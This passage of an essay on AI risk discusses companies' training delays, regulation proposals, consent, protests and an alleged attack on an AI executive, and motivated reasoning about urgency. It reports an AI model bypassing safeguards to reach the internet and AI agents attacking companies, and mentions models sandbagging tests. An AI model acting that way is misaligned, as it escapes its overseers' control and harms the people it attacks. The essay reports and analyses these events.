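Nine months after Anthropic weakened its promise, both companies could cite examples of real restraint. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Business Standard reports that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, and that OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors by pausing.

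In the September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He thought the models available by 2026 were "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

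On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and no incident had forced the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable, though safety research is exempt.

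The delay is difficult to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. One LessWrong commenter wondered whether the company had just reached a natural gap between training runs. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in its share prospectus on 26 October. Since a false statement there could get the company into legal trouble, even the sceptical Tech Trenches believes something was moved.

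How much this restraint set a company back depends partly on what its rivals were doing, and they weren't all slowing down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the month of OpenAI's pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei also says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic probably gave up time when its own policy no longer required it to. A company can evidently slow down a little without waiting for everyone else.

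The delay was small, however. METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled. At that rate, a year brings an extra year's worth of progress at the old pace, and a complete halt of six weeks would cancel less than a quarter of that extra progress. The delay is also far shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic also kept selling new products, releasing two more models on 9 November.

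Anthropic may have made a larger sacrifice earlier, in the same months that it dropped its written promise. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. But withholding a finished model only delays sales, and the company can meanwhile use the model to develop the next one.

Anthropic also has a new reason not to slow down, because Amodei now has to answer to public investors. The company listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering ever, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay. This doesn't show that investors like delays, because the shares had fallen the week before and index funds had to buy them that day. Still,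 investors didn't treat a six-week delay as a serious loss. They might react very differently to a delay of a year.

### Rules that would bind everyone

Both companies want rules that also slow their rivals. Amodei asks Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to limit how fast AI can improve itself. Under his plan, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successor. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, and the difference gives a rough idea of how much more restraint the company would accept if its competitors had to do the same.

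A few hours later, OpenAI published its proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want to limit how far superintelligence can exceed people. A News quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. In 2023 they had called superintelligence part of the path that technology was already on, but their new promise makes sense only if people can choose not to build it.

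Altman and Brockman would set the limits partly by "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Because OpenAI's plan relies on agreement between the companies, it would be quicker to start than Anthropic's, which relies on law, but also easier to abandon.

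The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam does not see these proposals as restraint. He objects that the biggest companies would end up writing the rules and shutting out newcomers, and that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could halt a company's work. Both dangers are real, but a rule that applies only to the most advanced models would not apply to most start-ups.

Governments may not cooperate either. President Trump answered the September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei was criticized earlier for asking for too little. In January he put powerful AI one or two years away but wanted transparency laws first and binding rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* pointed out that California had needed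 almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a fairly light transparency law. His November proposals largely address that criticism, though Congress still has to pass them.

So the evidence from 2026 supports a modest version of the fourth premise. The companies will accept delays of weeks, and sometimes months, without a guarantee that others will follow. They haven't shown that they would give up the lead, and they say they shouldn't have to do so alone.

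### Risking everyone's lives without asking them

Even a company that holds back more than its rivals is risking other people's lives. Häggström imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would say no. Häggström thinks Altman's choice to release a powerful new model is worse in one respect, because the taxi driver asked his passengers first and Altman did not ask the people he put at risk.

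He finds one precedent, the worry in 1945 that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The three physicists who studied the risk thought it very unlikely, but ended their report by saying that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". The army tested the bomb anyway. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it similarly wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that more research was needed.

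The report on the atmosphere is dated 1946, so nobody read that last sentence before the test. But the comparison still holds, because the people in charge knew they weren't certain. If anything, it makes the AI companies look better than they should. The physicists could work out from known physics how much heat the air would lose, but the companies have no theory that predicts what a more capable model will do. They rely on tests, and Häggström points out that a clever enough model might pretend to be less capable than it is during a test.

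The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would tolerate a 2% chance that AI development kills everyone, because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release had a 2% chance of ending the world, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. But it would have an 82% chance of surviving the first ten, so our survival of every release so far is only weak evidence against a risk that high.

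Häggström admits that the companies can't get consent the way a doctor does. If everyone on Earth had a veto, nobody could build anything that affected everyone, and most technological progress would stop, but without a veto, some people would face a risk they hadn't agreed to. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed.

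The companies' best reply is that people are already in danger, because other companies are building the same technology and everyone bears the risk whichever company builds it. If a careful company lowers the total risk, it makes each person safer, and people would presumably agree to that if asked. They also never consented to the diseases that AI might cure. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

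This is a good reply if the careful company lowers the total risk. Häggström says developers should have to prove that their models are safe. They should surely also have to prove that their taking part lowers the total risk, since they chose to join the race. "Someone else will do it" can't be enough, because every company in the race can say it, and together they create the danger that each cites.

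It also matters that the public can answer. A surgeon may operate without consent on an unconscious patient who would die if she waited for him to wake up. But the AI companies have been warning publicly about extinction since 2023, so there has been plenty of time to ask people what they want. Polls that Häggström cites suggest that most people in the West would like AI development to slow down.

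The companies have started to ask for consent by calling for laws. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that large Democratic gains in the midterms and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely. A vote in Congress would be much closer to consent than anything the companies have had so far, although Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk.

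## Breaking rules to slow AI: concealment, civil disobedience and violence

Some people who want AI stopped don't think they can wait for Congress. Wynd Kaufmyn, a former computer science teacher, helped block the doors of OpenAI's headquarters in 2025. She said she saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and asked people to imagine what they would do if they believed that.

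People with similar fears have acted on them in different ways. Some hide how worried they are so that politicians will keep listening to them. Others, like Kaufmyn, have sat in doorways until the police came, and prosecutors say one man tried to kill an executive.

### Hiding how worried you are

Suppose a policy adviser thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone, but she tells a senator only that AI poses "serious risks" and asks him for a modest law on testing. In October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture attacked this kind of reticence in an essay, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*.

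The adviser has a reasonable defence. The senator asked about testing, not about her private forecasts. If she starts by talking about extinction, he may stop inviting her, and someone who isn't worried at all may replace her. Her 30% is a rough guess that he could mistake for a measurement. She also believes the testing law would help.

Some readers of the essay objected that lies of omission aren't really lies. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up post, recounts one critic's argument that if leaving things out were lying, witnesses wouldn't need to swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth. He may be right about the word "lie", but courts want the whole truth because a witness can mislead a jury without saying anything false.

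Nobody can say everything, however, and *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* points out that even people who say only true things tend to pick the ones that make them look good. It compares a rule against lying to a patch on a badly designed AI, because the AI will probably find the nearest bad strategy that the patch doesn't forbid. Similarly, an adviser who wants to mislead the senator can do it with true sentences.

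A better test is whether the senator could fairly complain if he later found out what she thought. He would have little to complain about if the subject never came up. But if he asked whether the testing law would be enough and she said yes, she deceived him, and it doesn't matter that she did it to keep her influence.

Reticence also does more harm when many people choose it. Suppose the senator consults twenty advisers. Fifteen of them fear extinction, but only three say so, and he concludes that it's a fringe view. The twelve who kept quiet then notice that he doesn't take the three seriously, and feel they were wise to say nothing.

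Speaking frankly now seems less risky than the adviser fears. Christiano talks publicly about a possible disaster within six months while sitting on OpenAI's board. Leahy has become the US executive director of ControlAI, which Democracy Now! describes as an advocacy group that educates lawmakers and their staff. Both examples come from 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and frankness may well have been riskier in 2023. But an adviser who has sounded relaxed for three years will find it hard to explain why she suddenly wants emergency powers.

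### The Stop AI blockades

Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent global ban on developing superintelligence. The group says its members blocked a road outside OpenAI and an entrance to the company's offices in September and October 2024. On 22 February 2025, they chained the front doors of the headquarters shut and sat down in front of them.

One of them, Guido Reichstadter, also went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic's headquarters. He wanted Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to the technology's development. Amodei didn't respond, and Reichstadter stopped when his body began to fail. A hunger strike pressures others, but it is lawful and mainly harms the striker, so it doesn't need the excuse of an emergency.

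The blockades do need a justification, and there is a long tradition of justifying civil disobedience. In his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), Martin Luther King said that campaigners should establish the facts and try to negotiate before taking direct action, and that anyone who breaks an unjust law should do so openly and accept the penalty. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), described civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change laws or policies. He thought ordinary appeals should normally have failed first. Accepting the punishment shows that the protesters still respect the law as a whole.

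Rawls didn't think civil disobedience had to break the law it protests, so trespassing by Stop AI's members can count even if they don't think trespass laws are unjust. He was mainly concerned with serious violations of people's equal rights, and it isn't obvious that building a risky technology is one. But the complaint that it exposes everyone to a risk of death without asking them is at least related.

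The 2025 blockade was public, since the group's co-founder Sam Kirchner announced it through a bullhorn. It also seems to have been non-violent. A chained door could be dangerous in a fire, but the offices were closed that Saturday, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins later said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end", but her office's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* mentions only a chain, a padlock and people who refused to move.

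The members differ on accepting punishment. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that she was "willing to accept the consequences" (*A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, 2026), and she went to jail. Reichstadter announced in December 2025 that he would keep protesting at OpenAI, although a judge had barred him from the premises, and the police arrested him there the next day. Kirchner missed a hearing in November 2025, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest.

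Last resort is the hardest condition to meet. The police told the protesters they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, and the protesters also had lawful ways to press for a ban. But Rawls asked only that people try the ordinary methods in good faith, not that they try every method indefinitely. California's governor had vetoed the state's main AI safety bill in September 2024, and the companies were still racing. By the February blockade, Stop AI's members could fairly say that other people's patient lobbying had achieved very little.

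People who want to slow AI now have legal and political routes to pursue. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued five leading developers to freeze frontier AI development (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*), and a bill in Congress would ban superintelligence. Others still prefer direct action. In August 2026, about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before the authorities removed them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

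### The necessity defence

Stop AI's members admitted blocking the doors but hoped to persuade a jury that they had committed no crime. The necessity defence excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent a more serious harm, as when a hiker breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" as he put the chain through the door handles.

California courts apply the necessity defence narrowly. *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* (Simpson, 2026) summarises an April 2026 decision about activists who had entered poultry farms. The defence requires an emergency that threatens physical harm, with no legal alternative. The activists had consulted lawyers, hired a vet and trained volunteers well in advance, which the court took as evidence that they weren't responding to an emergency. They also hadn't used a state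 procedure for reporting cruelty to animals. In another Californian case, the judge didn't let a woman who took chickens from a slaughterhouse put the defence to the jury, according to Dorf on Law's *Acquittal, Nullification, and Winning by Losing* (2025).

The appeal court did reverse two of the poultry activist's convictions, because the jury should have considered whether he honestly believed, on legal advice, that necessity made his actions lawful. Such a mistake can be a defence to crimes that require a specific intent, but that doesn't make the belief correct, and he was still convicted of refusing to leave.

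Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* reports that she argued necessity, but the jury convicted her of all four misdemeanours. The judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business on free-speech grounds, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

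Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans", but the jurors didn't need to believe that AI was safe in order to convict her. They could have believed everything Russell said and still doubted that locking a closed office on a Saturday would prevent any of it. The blockade makes much more sense as a way to get attention than as a way to stop AGI, so it fits Rawls's account of civil disobedience better than it fits the necessity defence.

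The court's point about planning is a problem for anyone who fears a slow disaster. A person who expects a catastrophe in two years will plan a response, and the planning doesn't show that she is wrong. But if she has weeks to organise a blockade, she also has time to try legal options.

Courts also have a good reason to be strict. If a jury accepted that a blockade was justified because it might help prevent extinction, it would be hard to say which crimes couldn't be justified the same way, since nearly every crime is a lesser evil than everyone dying. An engineer who broke into a regulator's computers to speed up an AI he thought would cure cancer could make a similar claim.

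It is less clear whether the protest worked. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at the group's press conference on the first day of the trial. Kaufmyn's jailing got much more attention, because she was apparently the first person in the world to go to jail for protesting against AI development. By then she had started directing her efforts at City Hall, saying that legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

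### Threats and attacks in 2025 and 2026

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of threats that the authorities believed came from Kirchner. The next day Stop AI said publicly that he had assaulted another member, and that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against people working on superintelligence. Kirchner said he no longer belonged to the group. When Kaufmyn's trial began in 2026, nobody in Stop AI had seen Kirchner since. The reports describe only a feared attack, and no court has ruled on what he intended.

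The most serious case came on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to a gate, and then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. The complaint alleges that he had travelled to the city to kill the chief executive of an AI company, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026).

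Moreno-Gama faces two federal charges and about a dozen state charges, including attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty in May, as ABC Color's *Joven acusado de intentar matar al director de OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2026) reports. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Investigators say the suspect in the firebombing of Sam Altman's house was carrying a document warning of "our impending extinction". The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* quotes a line from it stating that if he was going to advocate killing, he "must lead by example". His lawyer says that he was having a mental-health crisis and that prosecutors have turned a property crime into attempted murder, according to Infobae's *El sospechoso del ataque en la casa de Sam Altman* (2026). Both accounts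 could be partly true. If the document is his, fear of extinction was at least his stated reason, but it doesn't explain why he acted when others with the same fear didn't.

Two days after the firebombing, somebody fired a gun from a moving car near Altman's home. The police arrested two people on suspicion of firing it negligently. Nobody has shown that the shooting was connected to AI, so it would be wrong to count it as a second attack by someone afraid of extinction.

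### Why campaigners reject violence

PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause on developing the most powerful AI, condemned the attack on Altman's home. So did the Future of Life Institute, another critic of the AI companies. Stop AI calls itself non-violent, and Reichstadter has said he would do "whatever it nonviolently takes". Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, who take the danger at least as seriously, have argued against private violence.

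One can easily argue that violence wouldn't work. If an attacker killed the head of a leading AI company and set the company back three months, AI as a whole would hardly slow down, because the company's competitors are rarely more than a few months behind. Frightened companies would also become more secretive, and politicians would avoid anyone who talked about extinction.

This argument is probably correct, but a movement shouldn't rely on it alone. Someone who hears only that violence would be bad for the cause may conclude that he needs a better plan, or that he should wait until the cause has nothing left to lose. The other arguments against violence are harder to escape:

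| Reason not to attack anyone | Does it apply to someone who is sure the attack would work? | Does it apply if he is right? |
|---|---|---|
| The attack would fail or backfire | He will deny it | No |
| Most people who reach this conclusion are wrong | Yes | No, but he can't know that he is the exception |
| Nobody is safe if people kill on the strength of private forecasts | Yes | Yes |
| The victim has a right not to be killed | Yes | Yes, unless the right has a threshold |

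Yudkowsky's corrupted-hardware argument supports the second reason in the table. Alexander's argument about assassins supports the third, and so does Yudkowsky's distinction between law and private violence, since people can read a law, argue about it and repeal it.

A threshold deontologist might say that the victim's right gives way when billions of lives are at stake, but a lone attacker would come nowhere near meeting Walzer's conditions for a supreme emergency. He has other ways to act, he holds no office, and he can't show that the killing would greatly reduce the danger. The victims would also include people with no say in what AI companies build. Officials said the attack on Altman's home was also directed at a security guard there.

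### Whether talk of extinction leads to violence

After the attack, some people blamed those who had warned about extinction. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) called the suspect an "AI doomer" in its headline. Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

The critics are right that ideas can help a violent person choose a target. Moreno-Gama would have had much less reason to travel from Texas to OpenAI's headquarters if he had never heard that AI might kill everyone. He had also been active on a PauseAI discussion forum two years before the attack. But FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* says it was unclear what had turned him from online discussion to violence, and forum activity that old is weak evidence that the forum caused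 the attack.

Other people heard the same warnings and hurt nobody, which suggests that believing in the danger isn't enough to make someone violent. If one in 100,000 people who took the warnings very seriously attacked someone, the other 99,999 would still have been peaceful, though even a tiny fraction of violent people can do terrible harm. Stop AI's members believed that extinction might be only a year away, and they warned the public about one of their own when they thought he had become dangerous.

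The AI companies' leaders have also spread the fear. Kaufmyn cited Altman's "lights out" remark when she explained why she had blocked OpenAI's doors. If it's true that AI might kill everyone, people need to be told, because they can't support a law against a danger they haven't heard about.

Campaigners can still choose their words more carefully. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, said at Stop AI's press conference before Kaufmyn's trial that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". He was urging non-violent action, but most people think you may use force against someone holding a gun to your head. Saying that a company is taking an unacceptable risk with everyone's lives is just as alarming and doesn't suggest that its staff are attackers whom anyone may shoot in self-defence.

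## The case that urgency is a sign of motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is steered towards a conclusion that the reasoner wants for reasons other than the evidence. Someone who wants to remove a rule, for example, has a reason to believe in an emergency, because an emergency gives them an excuse to remove it. People who suspect motivated reasoning behind emergency arguments about AI point out that a company asking for fewer rules, a general asking for more money and a charity asking for donations all do better when their listeners are frightened.

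Suspecting motivated reasoning behind urgent claims is reasonable, but the suspicion is easy to overstate because many such claims are true. An appeal to urgency is evidence of bias when the speaker gains from being believed, when it would stop others from checking the claim, and when it recommends something the speaker already wanted. A doctor who shouts for a defibrillator meets none of these conditions, since she gains nothing by it, everyone in the room can see the patient, and she had no prior wish to use the machine.

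### What an interested speaker's warning is worth

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a rival country is about to overtake yours in AI. A chief executive who would profit from your believing it tells you that it's true. If he would say so 90% of the time when it's true and 60% of the time when it's false, you should now be 60% sure. A retired spy with nothing to gain gives the same warning to a friend of yours, who also started at 50%. If she would give it 60% of the time when it's true and only 5% of the time when it's false, your friend should now be 92% sure.

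The chief executive's motive therefore makes his warning weak evidence, and readers need something stronger to go on. It doesn't make the warning false, or even less likely to be true than it was before he spoke.

Josh May, in *why smart people make weak arguments*, thinks that AI company leaders who make extravagant predictions aren't necessarily lying and have more likely convinced themselves. But their sincerity is weak evidence for the predictions if they would have convinced themselves whether or not the predictions were true.

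### The race with China

American technology companies have warned about China for almost ten years when they wanted something from the government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects these examples, among others:

| Year | Who warned about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman | Billions of dollars of government money for OpenAI |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg | Freedom to develop technologies such as facial recognition |
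| 2024 | A website that the investors Andreessen Horowitz paid for | The defeat of SB 1047, California's AI safety bill |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | A group that Meta funds | No "patchwork" of state AI laws |

In 2017 Altman told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The same threat has been cited to support requests first for money, then on facial recognition, and then on copyright.

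Politicians have made the same argument. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI in May 2025, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules. Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote both him and Vice-President Vance in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Vance feared that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against AI regulation in both parties.

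The argument that America must stay ahead of China can defeat even a very mild proposal. On 21 May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order hours before the ceremony. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) reports that the order set up a voluntary framework for companies to share new models with the government before release. Binkley's *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026) reports that Trump said America was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. This may not have been the whole reason, because Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites some sources who said that several chief executives couldn't attend. By September Trump had signed the accord that lets outside evaluators into the laboratories, so the race with China evidently didn't rule out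 oversight permanently.

People also use the race with China to argue for opposite policies. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) describes a conference at which Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but thought America should spread its technology around the world. Nvidia, which sells more AI chips than anyone, has called export controls "misguided". Each view suits the speaker's business, since chipmakers want customers and Anthropic would rather its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. When several people share a premise but each favors the policy that would help their own company, the premise probably didn't determine their positions.

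### Whether China is racing

A warning that China is racing to build AGI could be true even if it serves a company's interests. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge and takes the technology's dangers seriously, argues in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are racing to build AGI and China is not.

Transformer's article, by one of his co-authors, sets out the evidence. China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through existing industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project would require. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. *Against racing to AGI*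 (2025) also casts doubt on whether a race to AGI has begun.

The evidence about money and computing power is quite strong, but the evidence from published plans is weaker because governments can keep projects secret. America's published plans in 1943 did not reveal that it was building an atomic bomb. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and a company can come close to AGI even if its government hasn't decided to race.

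Ó hÉigeartaigh mainly criticizes the belief that whoever builds advanced AI first will dominate everyone else for good. In a longer paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he lists the assumptions behind this belief, including that AI will speed up AI research and that the leader can keep its lead indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes him as accepting that such a moment may plausibly come. But he thinks people in Washington treat this possibility as a fact, and that by acting on it they may create the race they fear. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that America's new AI plan, which opens by announcing a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

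Arbel and Tokson argue that a lead in AI doesn't last long. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and China's DeepSeek had one four months later. They admit that a few technologies, such as stealth aircraft, have stayed exclusive for decades, but these depend on factories and craft knowledge that a rival can't download. A four-month lead is hardly worth giving up safety rules for. They see self-improving AI as the strongest case for a lasting lead, but doubt that the gains would compound fast enough. They wrote this in May 2026, before METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at twice their earlier rate, and the possibility of self-improvement looks more important now.

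The critics of the race story have interests of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wants governments to take AI risk seriously. The foundation also funded two of the research institutes that, by Transformer's account, helped shape President Biden's policy of keeping advanced chips from China. Its money has supported both the race story and an attack on it, so it is difficult to tell who is right from who funds them.

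### The missile gap

Americans had a similar argument about the Soviet Union between 1957 and 1961. In August 1957 the Soviets tested the first intercontinental missile, and in October they launched the Sputnik satellite. Their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages. In 1958 the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that by 1961 the Soviet Union would have 1,000 intercontinental missiles and the United States 70. Senator John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on this warning in 1960.

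Many of the people who spread alarm about Soviet strength stood to gain from it. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, gave the highest estimates. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary who wanted to be president, got some of his figures from an executive at Convair, the company that built America's Atlas missile. President Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the figures, but some of his evidence came from secret spy flights, so he couldn't publish it.

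Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles did not exist. A new intelligence estimate that September gave the Soviet Union between 10 and 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalls hearing that August that the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers and missiles believed the Soviets had 1,000 missiles. A few weeks later he learned that they had four. America had about 40, ten times as many, but still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the years that followed.

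Ellsberg describes people who sincerely believed in the missile gap, not a conspiracy. He had believed in it himself, and he writes that he didn't join RAND's pension plan because he doubted he would live to draw the money. Army and Navy intelligence had said for years that the Soviets had only a few missiles. People at RAND dismissed these estimates because the Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for funds. The two services did have that motive, but their low estimates were correct.

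So suspicion of motives helped to mislead some of the country's cleverest analysts. Each service's interest in its own figures was a good reason to demand photographs, but analysts couldn't work out from it how many missiles there were.

### Why people might want an emergency

Fear can also distort the judgment of people who have nothing to sell. Valentine, a member of the LessWrong community since 2011, wrote in a June 2025 essay, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, that he suspects some people carry distress from very early in life, like that of an infant nobody picks up, and express it by describing the world as terrifying. When others agree, these people feel heard but not comforted, so they raise the alarm again, a little louder. He compares the result to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise in pitch for ever.

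He thinks this does moral harm. In his experience, two decades of trying to frighten people into action have led to deceit about what projects were for and a good deal of "the ends justify the means" thinking.

Valentine proposed that people stop and reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 still felt basically as it did in mid-2025. The proposal resembles a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically if it falls to a certain price. He regards AI as a real concern, isn't sure his theory is true, and admits it would be hard to disprove.

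Readers had good objections. One said that most people with fairly short timelines expected the crucial period to come between 2032 and 2037, so a quiet 2028 wouldn't surprise them. Another pointed out that a quiet 2028 would be evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but hardly any about how dangerous it will be. One *AI 2027* author replied that he had honestly believed its dates. His timelines had since lengthened by about a year, and he had found this "really nice, psychologically", a reaction we wouldn't expect from someone who needs to believe in doom.

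Events have also made the theory harder to test. As Valentine predicted, people were more alarmed in late 2026 than when he wrote, but by then OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. Distress from infancy could explain why somebody sounds desperate about that attack, but not why it happened.

A review of Anna Salamon's essay *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* gives a simpler psychological explanation. The reviewer admits to finding emergencies attractive because "all the moves are forced moves". When the house is on fire, nobody has to weigh awkward choices or take responsibility for the ones they didn't consider. Salamon tentatively suspects that some people turn to AI risk hoping an emergency will show them what really matters in life.

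This warning is more useful than Valentine's because people can check it against their own experience. If an engineer feels relieved when she concludes that she must leak her employer's secrets, she should ask whether she wanted to have no choice.

### Money and status among the worried

A person who works on AI risk may owe her salary, her friends and her reputation to the belief that AI is dangerous. If she came to think the danger was small, she would have to tell the people who fund her. Most people in the field were worried before they joined, so the job doesn't explain why they started to believe in the danger, though it might explain why few of them stop.

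The public can get a distorted picture even when every forecaster is honest, because alarming forecasts spread faster. A commenter on Valentine's essay called this the "memetic advantage" of short forecasts over long ones. If one forecaster in ten expects AGI in 2027, and journalists quote her nine times as often as each of the others, half the forecasts people read will be for 2027.

These motives are real, but smaller than the companies'. No charity that warns about AI has a stake comparable to the $81 billion that Anthropic raised from investors. Some people who are worried about AI have also been willing to lose money to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

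Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned that world-changing AI was imminent gave its makers free publicity and convinced the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. He may well be right about the effect, but if they helped the companies by accident, they weren't motivated by the companies' profits.

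### Motives for dismissing the danger

Szilard's alarm about a German bomb was sincere and reasonable in 1939, although he was a physicist asking the government to fund research in his own field. Nearly everyone who understood the subject had a stake in it, so officials who dismissed people for having a stake would have had almost no experts to consult.

People also gain by playing down danger. A company that says superintelligence is decades away gives Congress less reason to regulate it. Transformer quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", which suits an administration that wants to sell American AI technology abroad. Even people with no money at stake may prefer to believe the danger is small, because extinction is unpleasant to think about. May adds that incentives also mislead critics of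 AI, including intellectuals. A professor can make her name by exposing hype, and would then be embarrassed if AI turned out to work.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism

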